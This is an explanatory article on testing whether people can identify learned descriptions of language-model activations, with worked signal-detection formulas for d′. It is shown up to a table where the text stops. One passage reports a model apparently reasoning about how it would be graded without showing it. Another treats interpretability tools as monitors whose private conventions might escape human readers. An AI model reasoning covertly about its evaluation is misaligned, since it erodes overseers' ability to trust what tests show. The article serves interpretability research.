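# Testing whether people can identify descriptions of neural network activations: discrimination sensitivity as a measure of interpretability

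## Activations, descriptions and the people who read them

Discrimination sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is a measure from psychology of how well a person can tell two kinds of thing apart. Researchers can use it to test whether people understand descriptions of a neural network's internal activity. This activity consists only of numbers, so another trained system produces the descriptions. Researchers show a person, here called the reader, an input such as a photograph or a passage of text, along with several descriptions, only one of which belongs to that input. The reader picks a description in each of many trials, and researchers calculate a score from these choices.

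A network handles an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The list that a layer produces for a given input is an activation. Suppose that a very small language model has layers of six numbers, and that these are the activations of one layer at the last word of two unfinished sentences:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
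| "Whisk the eggs, then add the" | 0.8 | −1.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| "The court adjourned until" | 0.7 | −1.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 1.9 |

The two rows are nearly the same except in the fourth and sixth places. But a person looking at the table can't tell whether the fourth number has to do with food, giving orders, the word "the" or all of these at once. Training adjusts the numbers to help the model predict the next word, but it doesn't label them. Real activations are also far longer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model studied in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), produces a new activation of 4,096 numbers at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word).

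### One unit or one activation

Each column of the table shows how one position varies from input to input, and each row shows all the layer's activations for a single input. A description of a column is a quite different claim from a description of a row.

A unit is anything inside the network whose response researchers can measure across many inputs. It may be a single neuron, which is one column of the table, or, in image networks, a channel, which is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the picture. It may also be a learned direction, which is a fixed set of weights for summing the numbers in an activation. For example, the direction (0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0, −0.6) gives 0.8 × 2.4 − 0.6 × 0.0 = 1.92 on the sentence about eggs and 0.8 × (−0.2) − 0.6 × 1.9 = −1.30 on the sentence about the court.

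"Responds to dog faces" describes a unit. It is a generalisation, and it holds if the unit responds to dog faces at large and to little else. "The text is a recipe and the next word is an ingredient" describes one activation, on one occasion. Either may take the form of a sentence, a list of concepts or a set of pictures, as in these invented examples:

| Form | A unit, over many inputs | One activation, on one input |
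|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Responds to dog faces" | "The text is a recipe and the next word is an ingredient" |
| Concept list | dog, muzzle, snout, fur | recipe, instruction, eggs, noun comes next |
| Pictures | The nine photographs that drive the unit hardest, nearly all with a dog's face in them | For a photograph of a dog on a beach, the photographs with the closest activations: wet dogs, sand, surf |

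When a trained system produces such a thing to stand for a unit or an activation, it is a learned description. (It can also be a string of arbitrary symbols, whose meaning the reader has to work out from examples.)

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a unit in a small language model that seemed to respond to Arabic script, and they could test this by counting tokens. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the unit was active. The share was 98% among the strongest responses but only 25% among the weakest, so even for this unusually clear-cut unit, the label fits weak responses only loosely.

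Counting does not help with a single activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, the opening of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Their system then described the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The description was a series of fragments meaning, roughly, that the text was playful verse and that a rhyme or joke about a rabbit was coming. The model then wrote about "a starving rabbit". To test whether the description had identified a plan, the researchers changed the rabbit in it to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line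 with "mouse" or "house" instead.

### How a system learns to describe

Most learned descriptions come from an encoder and a decoder that are trained together. The encoder turns the activation into a description, and the decoder uses only that description to perform a task, usually rebuilding the activation. A network that learns to reproduce its own input in this way is called an autoencoder. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an autoencoder is useful only because the code passed from encoder to decoder is restricted. This forces the network to find a more concise representation of the input, which it could simply copy if the code were allowed to be as large.

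A sparse autoencoder (SAE) restricts the code by allowing only a few parts of it to be active at once. It approximates an activation **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a fixed baseline, each **d** is a learned direction and each f is the strength of that direction in this activation, never below zero. Training penalises the error of the approximation and also the sum of the strengths, so that nearly all of them end up at zero. The activation for the eggs sentence might come out as the baseline plus 2.1 times one direction and 0.7 times another. Bricken and colleagues rewrote a layer of 512 neurons in this way with 4,096 directions. They wanted more directions than neurons because single neurons had proved poor units to describe: one neuron in their model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests sent by web browsers and Korean text.

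Šekrst and Geld stress that SAE training doesn't reward directions for being understandable. A person or a second model has to examine the inputs that activate each direction most strongly and propose a label afterwards. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a language model that does this labelling directly. Its developers insert the direction into the model's internal state, and the model completes the phrase "The target concept is:". Once the directions have labels, the labels of the few active on a given input can serve as a list of concepts for that activation. SAEs can therefore supply descriptions of both directions and individual activations.

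A natural language autoencoder (NLA) encodes an activation as text, then tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two additional copies of the language model whose activations they want to describe. The first copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt in which the activation replaces the numbers that represent a placeholder, and writes four or five short passages of text. The second copy, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives only the text and outputs a list of numbers of the same length as the original activation.

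The score for the round trip is the squared distance between the two lists. If the reconstructor had returned (0.7, −1.2, 0.0, 2.1, −0.6, 0.2) for the eggs sentence, the differences from the true activation would be 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0 and −0.2, and their squares add up to 0.16. The actual method first rescales every activation to the same length. Each training step uses ordinary regression to nudge the reconstructor's output towards the correct numbers. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, or graded trial and error. In the baseline version trained in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), the verbalizer writes eight descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

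Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this score does not require the text to be readable, or even related to what the activation contains. Two further measures keep the output in English. Both copies first train on summaries written by another language model, and a penalty during the main training keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from them. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving.

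Decoders can also answer questions about a model. In Huang and colleagues' system, the encoder reduces the 4,096 numbers at each token to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts, and the decoder uses those 16 to answer. The encoder has no access to the question, so it cannot tailor the list to it.

### Why clarity ratings are not enough

One of Huang and colleagues' examples shows that a description can be useful to a decoder but hard for a person to interpret. A user asks a model about the warning signs of hormonal imbalance, and the decoder has to identify the gender that the model attributes to the user, which is male. The concepts that the researchers single out as relevant are labeled "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". With enough training, a decoder can learn to associate these concepts with male users. It also receives the concepts in numerical form, whereas a person sees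 only the labels, which an automated procedure added later, and might well take "Luis" beside a question about hormones for a mistake.

An NLA's fluent English makes the gap harder to see but does not close it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that the verbalizer is trained to write descriptions for the reconstructor but is then used to write them for people. In principle, the two models could learn conventions that nobody else shares. Training also never involves choosing between a description and a wrong alternative to find which one fits the activation.

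This matters in practice because developers now use NLAs to examine models before release. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs helped researchers find cases in which the model appeared to reason about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. However, their own tests of NLAs use language models to read the descriptions, so a good result does not show how well a person would do with the same text.

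A simple way to involve people is to ask them how clear a description is. In a study by Bricken and colleagues, one author scored neurons and SAE directions against a rubric without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0 and the median direction scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated sets of four generated images, each set representing one SAE unit, from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a concept. Scores like these are useful for comparing methods that differ a lot, but they reflect raters' judgements of the description, and a person can find a description clear and still misunderstand what it describes.

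Confidence in an interpretation of a unit may be a poor guide to how well people can predict the unit's responses. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed participants pictures representing units in six image models. Some participants clicked where they thought the unit would respond in a new photograph; others wrote down what they thought it represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Units from Meta's DINOv2 drew the highest average confidence, 3.68, but the least agreement between written descriptions. DINOv2 also came last on the clicking task, scoring 71 points against 86 for the best model, where chance is 50. The confidence averages ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68, so the ranking by confidence rests on small differences.

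In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the thing to be explained, which gave them more control over how correct the explanations were. Their 200 participants saw graphs of a quantity over time, with the region that had supposedly decided an AI's classification highlighted, and had to predict the classification. They did 20 rounds with feedback, then 20 without. The highlighting overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group, but participants weren't told this. Their ratings tracked their accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlighting. People who read a description of a real network don't know how correct it is, so we can't assume that their ratings reflect their accuracy. The analysis was exploratory, and highlighted graphs are quite different from sentences about activations, but the result gives little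 reason to use ratings in place of a test.

An alternative long used in explainable AI research is to judge an explanation by what people can predict with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) separates two versions: predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation, and predicting how the output would change if someone altered the input. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants predicted a model's output only slightly better than chance, and explanations gave them no measurable help, even with linear models, which many researchers had considered inherently interpretable. People can also be tested on their predictions about individual units. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people looked at the five images that most strongly activated a unit, worked out what it responded to (leafless branches in one case, bodies of water in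 the other) and then marked where it would be active in other images.

Prediction of this kind requires further inputs. A unit has many, but a description of one activation concerns a single input, so there is no further response to predict. An experimenter can instead put the right input among wrong ones, or the right description among wrong ones, and ask the reader to find the match. This identification test also works for units. Whether readers choose correctly tends to depend on whether they can use the description, not on how clear they find it. A correct choice still doesn't establish full understanding, because some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately and then described the wrong rule.

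The simplest result of such a test is the percentage of correct answers, but that percentage depends on the number of options. It can also mix how well a person's answers separate two classes with the person's tendency to favor one answer, two things that *Represented but misread* (2026) defines separately. The statistic d′ measures how well the answers separate the classes, apart from that tendency. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used d′ in this way to gauge whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones.

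## How an identification trial is built

Each question in an identification test is a trial, and its wrong options are distractors. This trial is invented:

For example, a participant reads "The nurse checked the chart, frowned and reached for **the**" and chooses which of four descriptions belongs to the word in bold: (A) a report on a football match in which the home side has just conceded, where the next word is a player's role, probably "goalkeeper"; (B) instructions for assembling a shelf whose panels are both now upright, where the next word is a part, probably "screw"; (C) a story set in a hospital in which a nurse has noticed something worrying, where the next word is an object within reach, probably "phone"; or (D) an article about the housing market after a recent rise in interest rates, where the next word is a group of people, probably "buyers".

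The answer is C.

### From a text to an answer

Researchers start by choosing a text and one word in it. Choosing at random from a large collection is safest, because researchers who read the descriptions first will tend to pick texts whose descriptions came out well.

Random choice works less well for units because most concepts are rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that a small random sample is likely to contain no example of the concept. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people two photographs, one from each end of a unit's responses to 50,000 images, and asked which would strongly activate the unit. They wanted to measure the best performance people could reach, and they warn that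 less extreme photographs might give a different result.

The experimenter then runs the network on the text and saves the activation that one layer produces at the chosen word. The encoder turns this activation into a description, here option C. It has no access to the distractors, so, as Denamganaï notes, it can't word the description to exclude a particular one. The description will rule out a distractor only if the encoder's usual way of describing activations happens to do so.

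The easiest distractors to obtain are descriptions the same system has already written for other activations, like A, B and D. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, built five-option trials this way for units they had extracted from the neurons of two language models. Their sample question gives the sentence "It wasn't what I expected at all", with "wasn't" marked as the word that activated the neuron. The correct description concerns negation. The four distractors, drawn at random from other neurons, concern riding, obedience, programming and future scheduling. A language model answered these questions, and three graduate students answered 50 of them as a check on the model.

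Researchers then shuffle the options for each reader, because some people favour the first or last one. Shuffling spreads this preference evenly over right and wrong answers. Researchers can also give a language model the same question twice, with the options in a different order. In a separate two-option test, Avrahamy and colleagues showed the model each pair of descriptions in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed.

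Finally, the reader chooses an answer. Recording which distractor each reader picked is more useful than recording only whether they were right, because it shows what they confused the answer with. Borowski and colleagues also recorded response times and confidence. Their participants clicked a number from 1 to 3 beside a photograph, so one click gave both their choice and their confidence in it.

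### Yes or no, two options or several

In the simplest format, the reader sees a single description and judges whether it matches the text. Some of the pairs have to be mismatched, or a reader who always answers "yes" will get a perfect score. Readers also have no other description to compare it with, so they must decide for themselves how close a match has to be. One reader may accept option C because the scene is right, while another who understands it equally well rejects it because the text doesn't mention a phone. Researchers can distinguish understanding from leniency by counting "yes" answers separately for matching and mismatched pairs. The format also resembles how people would use descriptions in practice, because someone inspecting a model usually has one description and has to decide whether to believe it.

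Oikarinen and colleagues used yes/no questions to check descriptions of units. Paid online raters said whether a concept was present in an image, and the researchers measured how closely these answers followed the unit's activations. Even for clear concepts such as "lizard", the raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem when the concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard. At that error rate, raters would correctly say "yes" to about 87 of them and wrongly say "yes" to about 1,287 of the other 9,900, so about 94% of their "yes" answers would be wrong. If half of the images contained lizards, only 13% of their "yes" answers would be wrong.

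Many earlier studies avoided this problem by showing raters only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this tests only whether the description fits those images, not whether other images that fit the description also activate the unit. For example, the description "animal" would pass this test for a unit that responds only to lizards.

When readers see two descriptions side by side, they only have to decide which is better, so leniency matters much less. Denamganaï points out that any yes/no question about a claim can take this form if the other option is the claim's negation, since exactly one of the two is true. If the other option is a different specific claim, both could be wrong, as with "probably 'phone'" and "probably 'syringe'". However, readers can also choose a description they don't understand because they have rejected the other one.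 Colin and colleagues found that people beat chance on two-option picture trials even when the pictures meant to show what activates a unit carried almost no information about it.

Using four options instead of two lowers the expected score from guessing from 50% to 25%, and a reader who works by elimination has to reject three descriptions. But it also adds reading, since an NLA's descriptions have four or five passages each, which makes 16 to 20 passages per trial.

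More distractors also make it more likely that one of them is true of the activation. Denamganaï distinguishes between where a description came from and whether it is true of an activation. A description of another hospital story might fit the nurse's text just as well, and a reader who picked it would be marked wrong despite having understood everything. Even in a well-made trial, the answer scored as correct is the description that came from this activation, though others may also be true of it.

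In the reverse direction, the reader receives one description and picks the input it belongs to from several. Borowski and colleagues' trials work this way, with pictures as the description and photographs as the inputs. The two directions can give different scores for the same description. Suppose the system had written only "A story. Something has gone wrong." A reader with the nurse's text could still choose this over descriptions about football, shelves and house prices, but a reader who had to match it to one of four unhappy stories could only guess. The reverse direction therefore exposes vague descriptions if the inputs are similar enough. Readers also cannot use differences in style between descriptions, because they see only one, although they may still pick an input because it is unusual.

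Any of these formats can include a "cannot tell" button. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, offered one in a test of whether people could recognise heavily distorted images, and counted its use separately from accuracy. The button records how often readers have no idea, which a forced choice does not, but it makes scores depend again on leniency, here a reader's willingness to guess. For example, two readers might each know the answer to 40 of 100 four-option trials and have no idea about the other 60. One never presses the button, guesses 15 of the 60 correctly and scores 55%. The other presses it 60 times and scores 40% of all trials, or 100% of the ones they answered. People who feel that they are guessing are also often right more than a quarter of the time, and pressing the button leaves this partial knowledge unrecorded.

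### What the distractors test

The same text and the same correct description can make an easy trial or a very hard one. Each of these distractors could replace A, B or D:

| Where the distractor comes from | Example | What the reader has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated text | Report on a football match. The home side has just conceded. Next word: a player's role, probably "goalkeeper". | The subject |
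| Another text on the same topic | Leaflet for hospital patients. It lists the signs of infection. Next word: a symptom, probably "fever". | The kind of text and what happens in it |
| A neighbouring word, "chart", in the same text | Story set in a hospital. A nurse is reading a patient's notes. Next: a comma, then her reaction. | How far the text has got |
| The correct description with one claim altered | Story set in a hospital. A nurse has noticed something reassuring. Next word: an object within reach, probably "phone". | That she frowned |

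When the distractor is the football report, readers can choose option C from the word "hospital" alone, even if everything else in it is false. So if readers score 95% with unrelated distractors, the descriptions convey the topic, but we know little about the rest of their content. Denamganaï makes the same point about communication in general. Coarse distinctions are enough to rule out random distractors, but ruling out one that differs in a single detail requires communicating that detail.

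A distractor from a neighbouring word is harder to reject because most of it is true. The nurse did read the notes, for example. The distractor is wrong only as a description of the activation at the last word, where she has already reacted and a comma can't come next. Researchers have to mark the word being described, because the trial makes sense only if the reader knows which word it is.

Altering one claim gives the most precise test, but it works only for claims that readers can check against the input. Suppose the altered version changed "phone" to "syringe" instead. The text doesn't reveal which word the model expected, so even a perfect reader would have to guess, and a score of 50% wouldn't measure how well people read. Denamganaï restricted his altered descriptions to checkable claims, and acknowledges that this leaves out what overseers most need to know, such as what a model plans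 or intends.

Altered descriptions are also difficult to make. When Denamganaï replaced single words automatically, some replacements were implausible, some might have been true of the conversation, and some didn't fit the grammar or meant the same as the original word. He added a filter for each problem, but the filters couldn't guarantee that the new claim was false. For his main test, he had a language model rewrite one claim at a time while keeping the length, grammar and style, which changed only about 2 to 4% of the wording. A second check, also by a language model, confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the descriptions with one altered claim. Without that check, many of the trials might have had two right answers. An automated reader that never preferred another conversation's description to the correct one did only slightly better than chance when the alternative was an altered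 description that had passed the check.

### Clues that give the answer away

Readers can sometimes find the correct option without understanding it. In the invented trial, "nurse" is in the text and in option C but in no other option, so someone who knew no English could choose C by matching the word. Avrahamy and colleagues' sample question has the same problem, because the correct description lists "wasn't" as an example of negation and "wasn't" is the marked word in the sentence.

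| Clue | How it helps the reader | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The correct option is much longer than the others | Choose distractors of similar length |
| Style | One system wrote the correct option and another wrote the distractors | Take every option from one system, or have one model rewrite them all |
| Copied words | Only the correct option repeats words from the input | Choose distractors that repeat as many, or reword the correct option |
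| Repeated options | The reader remembers a distractor from an earlier trial | Show each description to a reader only once |
| Shared content | Each distractor alters a different claim, so the correct option is the one most like all the others | Use two options, or vary two claims so that each version of each claim appears in two of the four options |

If researchers reword a description, for example by changing "nurse" to "member of staff", they are testing their own edit instead of what the system wrote. When a unit responds to the word "wasn't", that word belongs in the description, and it makes more sense to add distractors that also contain it than to remove it. Paraphrase is more useful as a separate check. If scores fall when another writer rewords the correct descriptions without changing their meaning, readers were probably relying on the original wording.

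Readers may also reject an altered description just because it sounds edited. To test for this, researchers can edit other descriptions by the same amount without changing their meaning. Borji used a similar control for images, comparing each distortion with random noise of the same size so that only the pattern differed.

Researchers also need controls that can reveal clues they haven't thought of. In one such control, readers choose among the four descriptions without seeing the text. If they score above 25%, the descriptions themselves contain a clue to the correct answer. Borowski and colleagues ran similar trials, in which people saw the two photographs without any pictures describing the unit, and scored close to chance.

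Another control is to shuffle the descriptions among the texts, so that the option counted as correct belongs to a different text. Scores should then fall to chance. If they don't, readers are responding to the position, length or style of that option. Neither control detects copied words, because hiding the text or shuffling the descriptions also removes the overlap.

The third control is a text-only baseline, in which a person or a language model writes descriptions from the text without seeing the activation. Most competent summaries of the nurse's text would mention a hospital and a worried nurse. If readers identify these summaries as often as they identify the learned descriptions, a high score shows that people can match a summary to a text, but not that the system extracted anything from the activation. Denamganaï notes that in his own study, a reader with only the conversation could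 in principle have told the true and altered descriptions apart, and that he did not test how well such a reader would do.

### Instructions, practice and feedback

People need to know what a description is about before they can match it to anything. Colin and colleagues told participants to look for a "visual element" that wasn't necessarily the main object in the picture. Borowski and colleagues told people without technical training that the pictures were the "favorite images" of a "computer program", and asked which new photograph would also be a favorite. In the invented trial, readers have to know that a description may include a guess about the next word, or they might reject option C because there is no phone in the text.

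Practice trials show whether participants have understood the instructions. Borowski and colleagues used different units for practice and for the main trials, so that people learned the task without learning the answers. They also included attention checks in which one of the two photographs was a copy of a picture already on the screen. Borji used undistorted images as checks and set a different pass mark for each collection of images, because some very small images are hard to recognise even without distortion. A text version of an attention check could include a description that quotes the sentence word for word.

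Researchers often use these results to decide whose answers to keep. Colin and colleagues kept participants who got at least four of six practice trials right, passed all four attention checks and took a normal amount of time. Of about 440 participants, 377 qualified. Excluding people who weren't paying attention is reasonable, but excluding those who fail practice can also remove people who tried but couldn't understand the descriptions. The average then overstates how well people in general would do.

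Giving feedback during the main trials changes what they measure, because readers can learn from it. Borowski and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every trial, which suited their aim of finding the best performance people could reach. If the descriptions were arbitrary strings such as "kq vv ro", everyone would start by guessing, but after enough corrections a reader might work out that "kq" goes with hospitals. With English descriptions, readers can learn that a system writes "worrying" whenever a sentence contains any strong emotion. They can also learn that the longest option is usually right.

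An overall score can hide this. Suppose that two readers each complete four blocks of trials with four options:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Second reader | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 60% |

The first reader could understand the descriptions from the start, though not perfectly. The second began at chance and learned a code that may not work for other topics or another system's descriptions. Someone reading a description for the first time to check what a model is doing is in the same position as the second reader in block 1.

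Denamganaï compares this situation to zero-shot coordination, the problem of getting AI agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. A person who reads an NLA's descriptions is such a partner.

To measure how well people can read the descriptions without training, researchers can withhold feedback during the main trials and report the first block separately. Readers may still learn a little, since they notice patterns across descriptions even when nobody corrects them. The score after training is also useful, because an analyst who worked with the same system every day would learn the patterns in its descriptions. The fairest way to measure that score is to train readers with feedback, then test them without it on inputs and descriptions they haven't seen.

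## Computing sensitivity from readers' choices

Signal detection theory models how people make choices like those in identification trials. Researchers use it to estimate sensitivity (d′) while accounting for a reader's leniency and the number of options.

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the theory to work published in 1954. Green (2020), in *A homily on signal detection theory*, recalls joining Wilson Tanner and John Swets at the University of Michigan, where they developed a new way of thinking about the sensitivity of the senses. Green and Swets described the theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), and Macmillan and Creelman wrote a user's guide, *Detection theory* (1991). In a typical hearing experiment, a listener says after each trial whether there was a tone. Psychologists call a trial with a tone a "signal trial" and one without a tone a "noise trial".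 They use the same labels outside hearing research, in areas such as lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury decisions (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). In an identification test, a text paired with its own description is the signal, and a text paired with another description is the noise.

### Evidence and the criterion

Suppose a reader has the sentence about the nurse and one description. The theory assumes that everything the reader notices adds up to one number, the strength of the evidence that the two match. If the description mentions a hospital, the number goes up, and if it mentions football, the number goes down. Matching pairs usually produce stronger evidence than mismatched ones, but not always, because some correct descriptions are vague, some wrong ones share a topic with the text, and readers' attention varies.

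In the standard version of the theory, the evidence from matching pairs follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and so does the evidence from mismatched pairs. The two curves have the same standard deviation but different means, and d′ is the distance between the means:

d′ = (mean for matching pairs − mean for mismatched pairs) / standard deviation

A reader with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two kinds of pair apart. As d′ increases, the curves overlap less and the reader has to make fewer mistakes.

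The reader says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example where d′ is 2. If the criterion is half a standard deviation above the mean for mismatched pairs, the reader accepts 93% of the matching pairs and 31% of the mismatched ones. If the reader becomes stricter and raises the criterion by one standard deviation, these figures fall to 69% and 7%, but d′ is still 2.

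The word "sensitivity" can be confusing here. *Represented but misread* notes that in machine learning it means the share of true cases that a system detects, and doctors use it the same way for diagnostic tests. A reader who says "yes" to everything has perfect sensitivity by that definition but a d′ of 0.

### Yes/no trials

Researchers infer the evidence from two percentages because they can't observe it directly. The hit rate, H, is the percentage of matching pairs to which the reader says "yes". The false-alarm rate, F, is the percentage of mismatched pairs to which the reader says "yes".

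The function z converts a proportion into the point on a normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with that proportion of the area to its left. Half the area is to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% is to the left of the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel, the function is NORMSINV.

If a reader accepts 84% of matching pairs, the criterion must be about one standard deviation below the mean for matching pairs. In general, z(H) is the distance from the criterion up to that mean, and z(F) is the distance from the criterion up to the mean for mismatched pairs. (It is negative when the criterion is above that mean, as it usually is.) Subtracting one from the other leaves the distance between the means, whatever the criterion was:

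d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The second formula gives c, the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two means. The value of c is negative for lenient readers and positive for strict ones.

Suppose that two readers, Ana and Ben, each judge 100 matching and 100 mismatched pairs:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
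| Ana | 0.80 | 0.30 | 75% | 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Ben | 0.95 | 0.45 | 75% | 1.645 + 0.126 = 1.77 | −0.76 |

Ana and Ben got the same number right, but Ben has the higher d′. He lost points by accepting too often. With a criterion at the midpoint, he would have got 81% right, while Ana would have stayed at 75%.

Papers measure the criterion c from different zero points. In Landy's worked example, an observer has 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials, which gives a d′ of 1.17. Landy measures the criterion from the noise mean and gets 0.385. Measured from the midpoint between the noise and signal means, it is −0.20, so the same observer could look strict in one paper and lenient in another.

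A reader's criterion in a test is also a poor guide to what they would do when inspecting a real model. Half of the pairs in a test usually match, but a good system might produce descriptions that are right 90% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the criterion that gives the most correct answers is

c = ln(share of mismatched pairs / share of matching pairs) / d′

If 90% of the descriptions are right, the best criterion for someone with Ana's d′ is ln(0.1/0.9)/1.37, or −1.61. With that criterion, she would accept 99% of the right descriptions and 82% of the wrong ones. She would be correct 91% of the time, hardly better than the 90% she would get by always saying "yes" without reading. Landy reports that people move their criterion in the right direction when the proportions change, but not as far as they should according to the formula.

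The same calculations work for machines. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses both formulas to study when language models act, where a hit means that the model acted when it should have. Green, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features*, calculated d′ for people and neural networks judging which way a striped pattern was tilted. Researchers can compare readers with decoders in the same way.

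### Two options

The theory assumes that when a reader chooses between two descriptions, each description produces its own evidence, and the reader picks the one with more evidence.

To find how often this choice is correct, let the evidence for the distractor have a mean of 0 and the evidence for the correct option a mean of d′, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reader is right whenever the correct option's evidence minus the distractor's is above zero. On average this difference is d′. If the two amounts vary independently, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances, 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. Zero therefore lies d′/√2 standard deviations below the average difference. With Φ as the reverse of z, the function that turns a position on the normal curve into the proportion below it, this gives

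proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

A reader who gets 80% of two-option questions right has a d′ of √2 × 0.842 = 1.19. The same reader would get at most 72% of yes/no questions right if half of the pairs matched. Two-option questions are easier because the reader can compare the descriptions, and the factor of √2 corrects for this advantage.

Researchers sometimes leave out the division by √2. They can treat "left" as "yes", so that choosing left is a hit when the correct description is on the left and a false alarm when it is on the right. For the reader above, z(0.80) − z(0.20) = 1.68. This difference is √2 times the d′ for yes/no trials, so Landy gives it a separate symbol, and researchers have to divide it by √2 before comparing it with yes/no results.

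### Ratings and the ROC curve

A yes/no answer shows only which side of the criterion the evidence fell on. A rating contains more information. Suppose that Ana had rated each of her 200 pairs instead:

| Rating | 100 matching pairs | 100 mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Surely a match | 50 | 10 |
| Probably a match | 30 | 20 |
| Probably not | 15 | 30 |
| Surely not | 5 | 40 |

Researchers can turn these ratings into yes/no answers using three different criteria. If only "surely a match" counts as "yes", the hit rate is 0.50 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10. Adding "probably a match" gives 0.80 and 0.30, the same rates as before. Adding "probably not" gives 0.95 and 0.60. The three estimates of d′ are 1.28, 1.37 and 1.39, close enough for a single value to fit them all.

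A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible criterion. It starts at (0, 0), where the reader accepts nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where the reader accepts everything. If the reader can't tell the pairs apart, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The better the reader can tell them apart, the more the curve bends towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all criteria, and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance.

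This area has a simple meaning. Take one of Ana's matching pairs and one of her mismatched pairs at random. The AUC is the probability that the matching pair produced more evidence, which is also the probability that she would choose correctly between them in a two-option trial. Landy proves this by cutting the area into thin horizontal strips. The height of each strip is the share of matching pairs whose evidence has a particular strength, and its width is the share of mismatched pairs with weaker evidence. Height times width is therefore the probability of one way of being right, and the strips together make up all of them. The proof doesn't require normal curves. If they are normal and equally wide, then

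AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

which is the formula for two options again. Ana's d′ of 1.37 gives an AUC of 0.83, so we would expect her to get 83% of two-option trials right. Ben's gives 0.89.

Researchers can also measure the area by joining the points with straight lines, which avoids assuming any particular curve. Ana's ratings then give 0.81. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this method generally underestimates the area, because the true curve lies above the lines. *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided* used it, with four ratings from "likely-no" to "likely-yes", to avoid assumptions about the distributions.

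### Four, eight or more options

With more distractors, the correct option has to beat all of them. Let m be the number of options, including the correct one. The proportion correct is

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where the integral runs over every possible value of x, the evidence for the correct option. The first factor, φ(x − d′), is the height at x of a normal curve centred on d′, and it reflects how often the correct option produces that much evidence. Φ(x) is the probability that one distractor produces less. Raising it to the power m − 1 gives the probability that every distractor does.

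In a four-option trial, for example, if the evidence x for the correct option equals the distractors' average of 0, each distractor has a 50% chance of falling below it, and all three do so 12.5% of the time. At x = 1 the probability that all three fall below is 0.841³, or 60%, and at x = 2 it is 93%. The integral averages these probabilities, weighting each by how often its value of x occurs. For a reader with a d′ of 1, the average is 55%.

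| d′ | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
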